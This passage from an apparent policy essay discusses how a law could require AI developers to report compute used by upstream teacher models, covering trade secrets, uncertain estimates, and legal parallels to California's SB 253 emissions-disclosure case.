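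Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Disclosing a teacher model's compute reveals roughly what the model cost, and disclosing the size of a synthetic dataset reveals something about how its owner trains models. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies then building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. The harm would be smaller if the buyer and the teacher's owner reported separately and confidentially, because neither would need to see the other's figures.

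Poor data is the best argument against attaching legal duties to the upstream line. If the hypothetical student model's lineage total could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ would make the developer's duties depend on a guess. Developers would have a strong incentive to choose the lowest defensible estimate, and the regulator could rarely prove them wrong.

If the line triggered no duties, most of that pressure would disappear. A developer could honestly report a wide range, labeled as an estimate, without crossing a threshold. The regulator would still learn which companies had replaced their own compute with purchases, and could examine more closely a student model with a small total of its own but a very large teacher.

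SB 253 requires companies only to disclose their emissions, not to limit them, but the Ninth Circuit found its Scope 3 part probably unconstitutional. When discussing a companion law on climate risk, the court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. An American compute law that required developers to publish figures about other companies' models could therefore face the same objection. A confidential report to a regulator might be easier to defend in court than a public one.

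A developer can report much of its upstream compute without other companies' figures. It knows how much compute it used on its own earlier teacher models, which outside models it used and how many tokens it bought from each. These facts concern its own operations and purchases, much like the Scope 1 and 2 figures that the court allowed. A law could require them soon after the figures for direct and rented compute, and later require the owners of large teacher models to report training compute. Drafters could also put each stage in a separate provision and state that the others survive if a court strikes one down. That would answer in advance the question now before the trial court in California.

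A boundary without legal consequences would still need enforcement. Half of the technology companies' emissions went unreported when reporting was optional, and a $500,000 fine would do little to deter a developer that spends $80 million on a single dataset.
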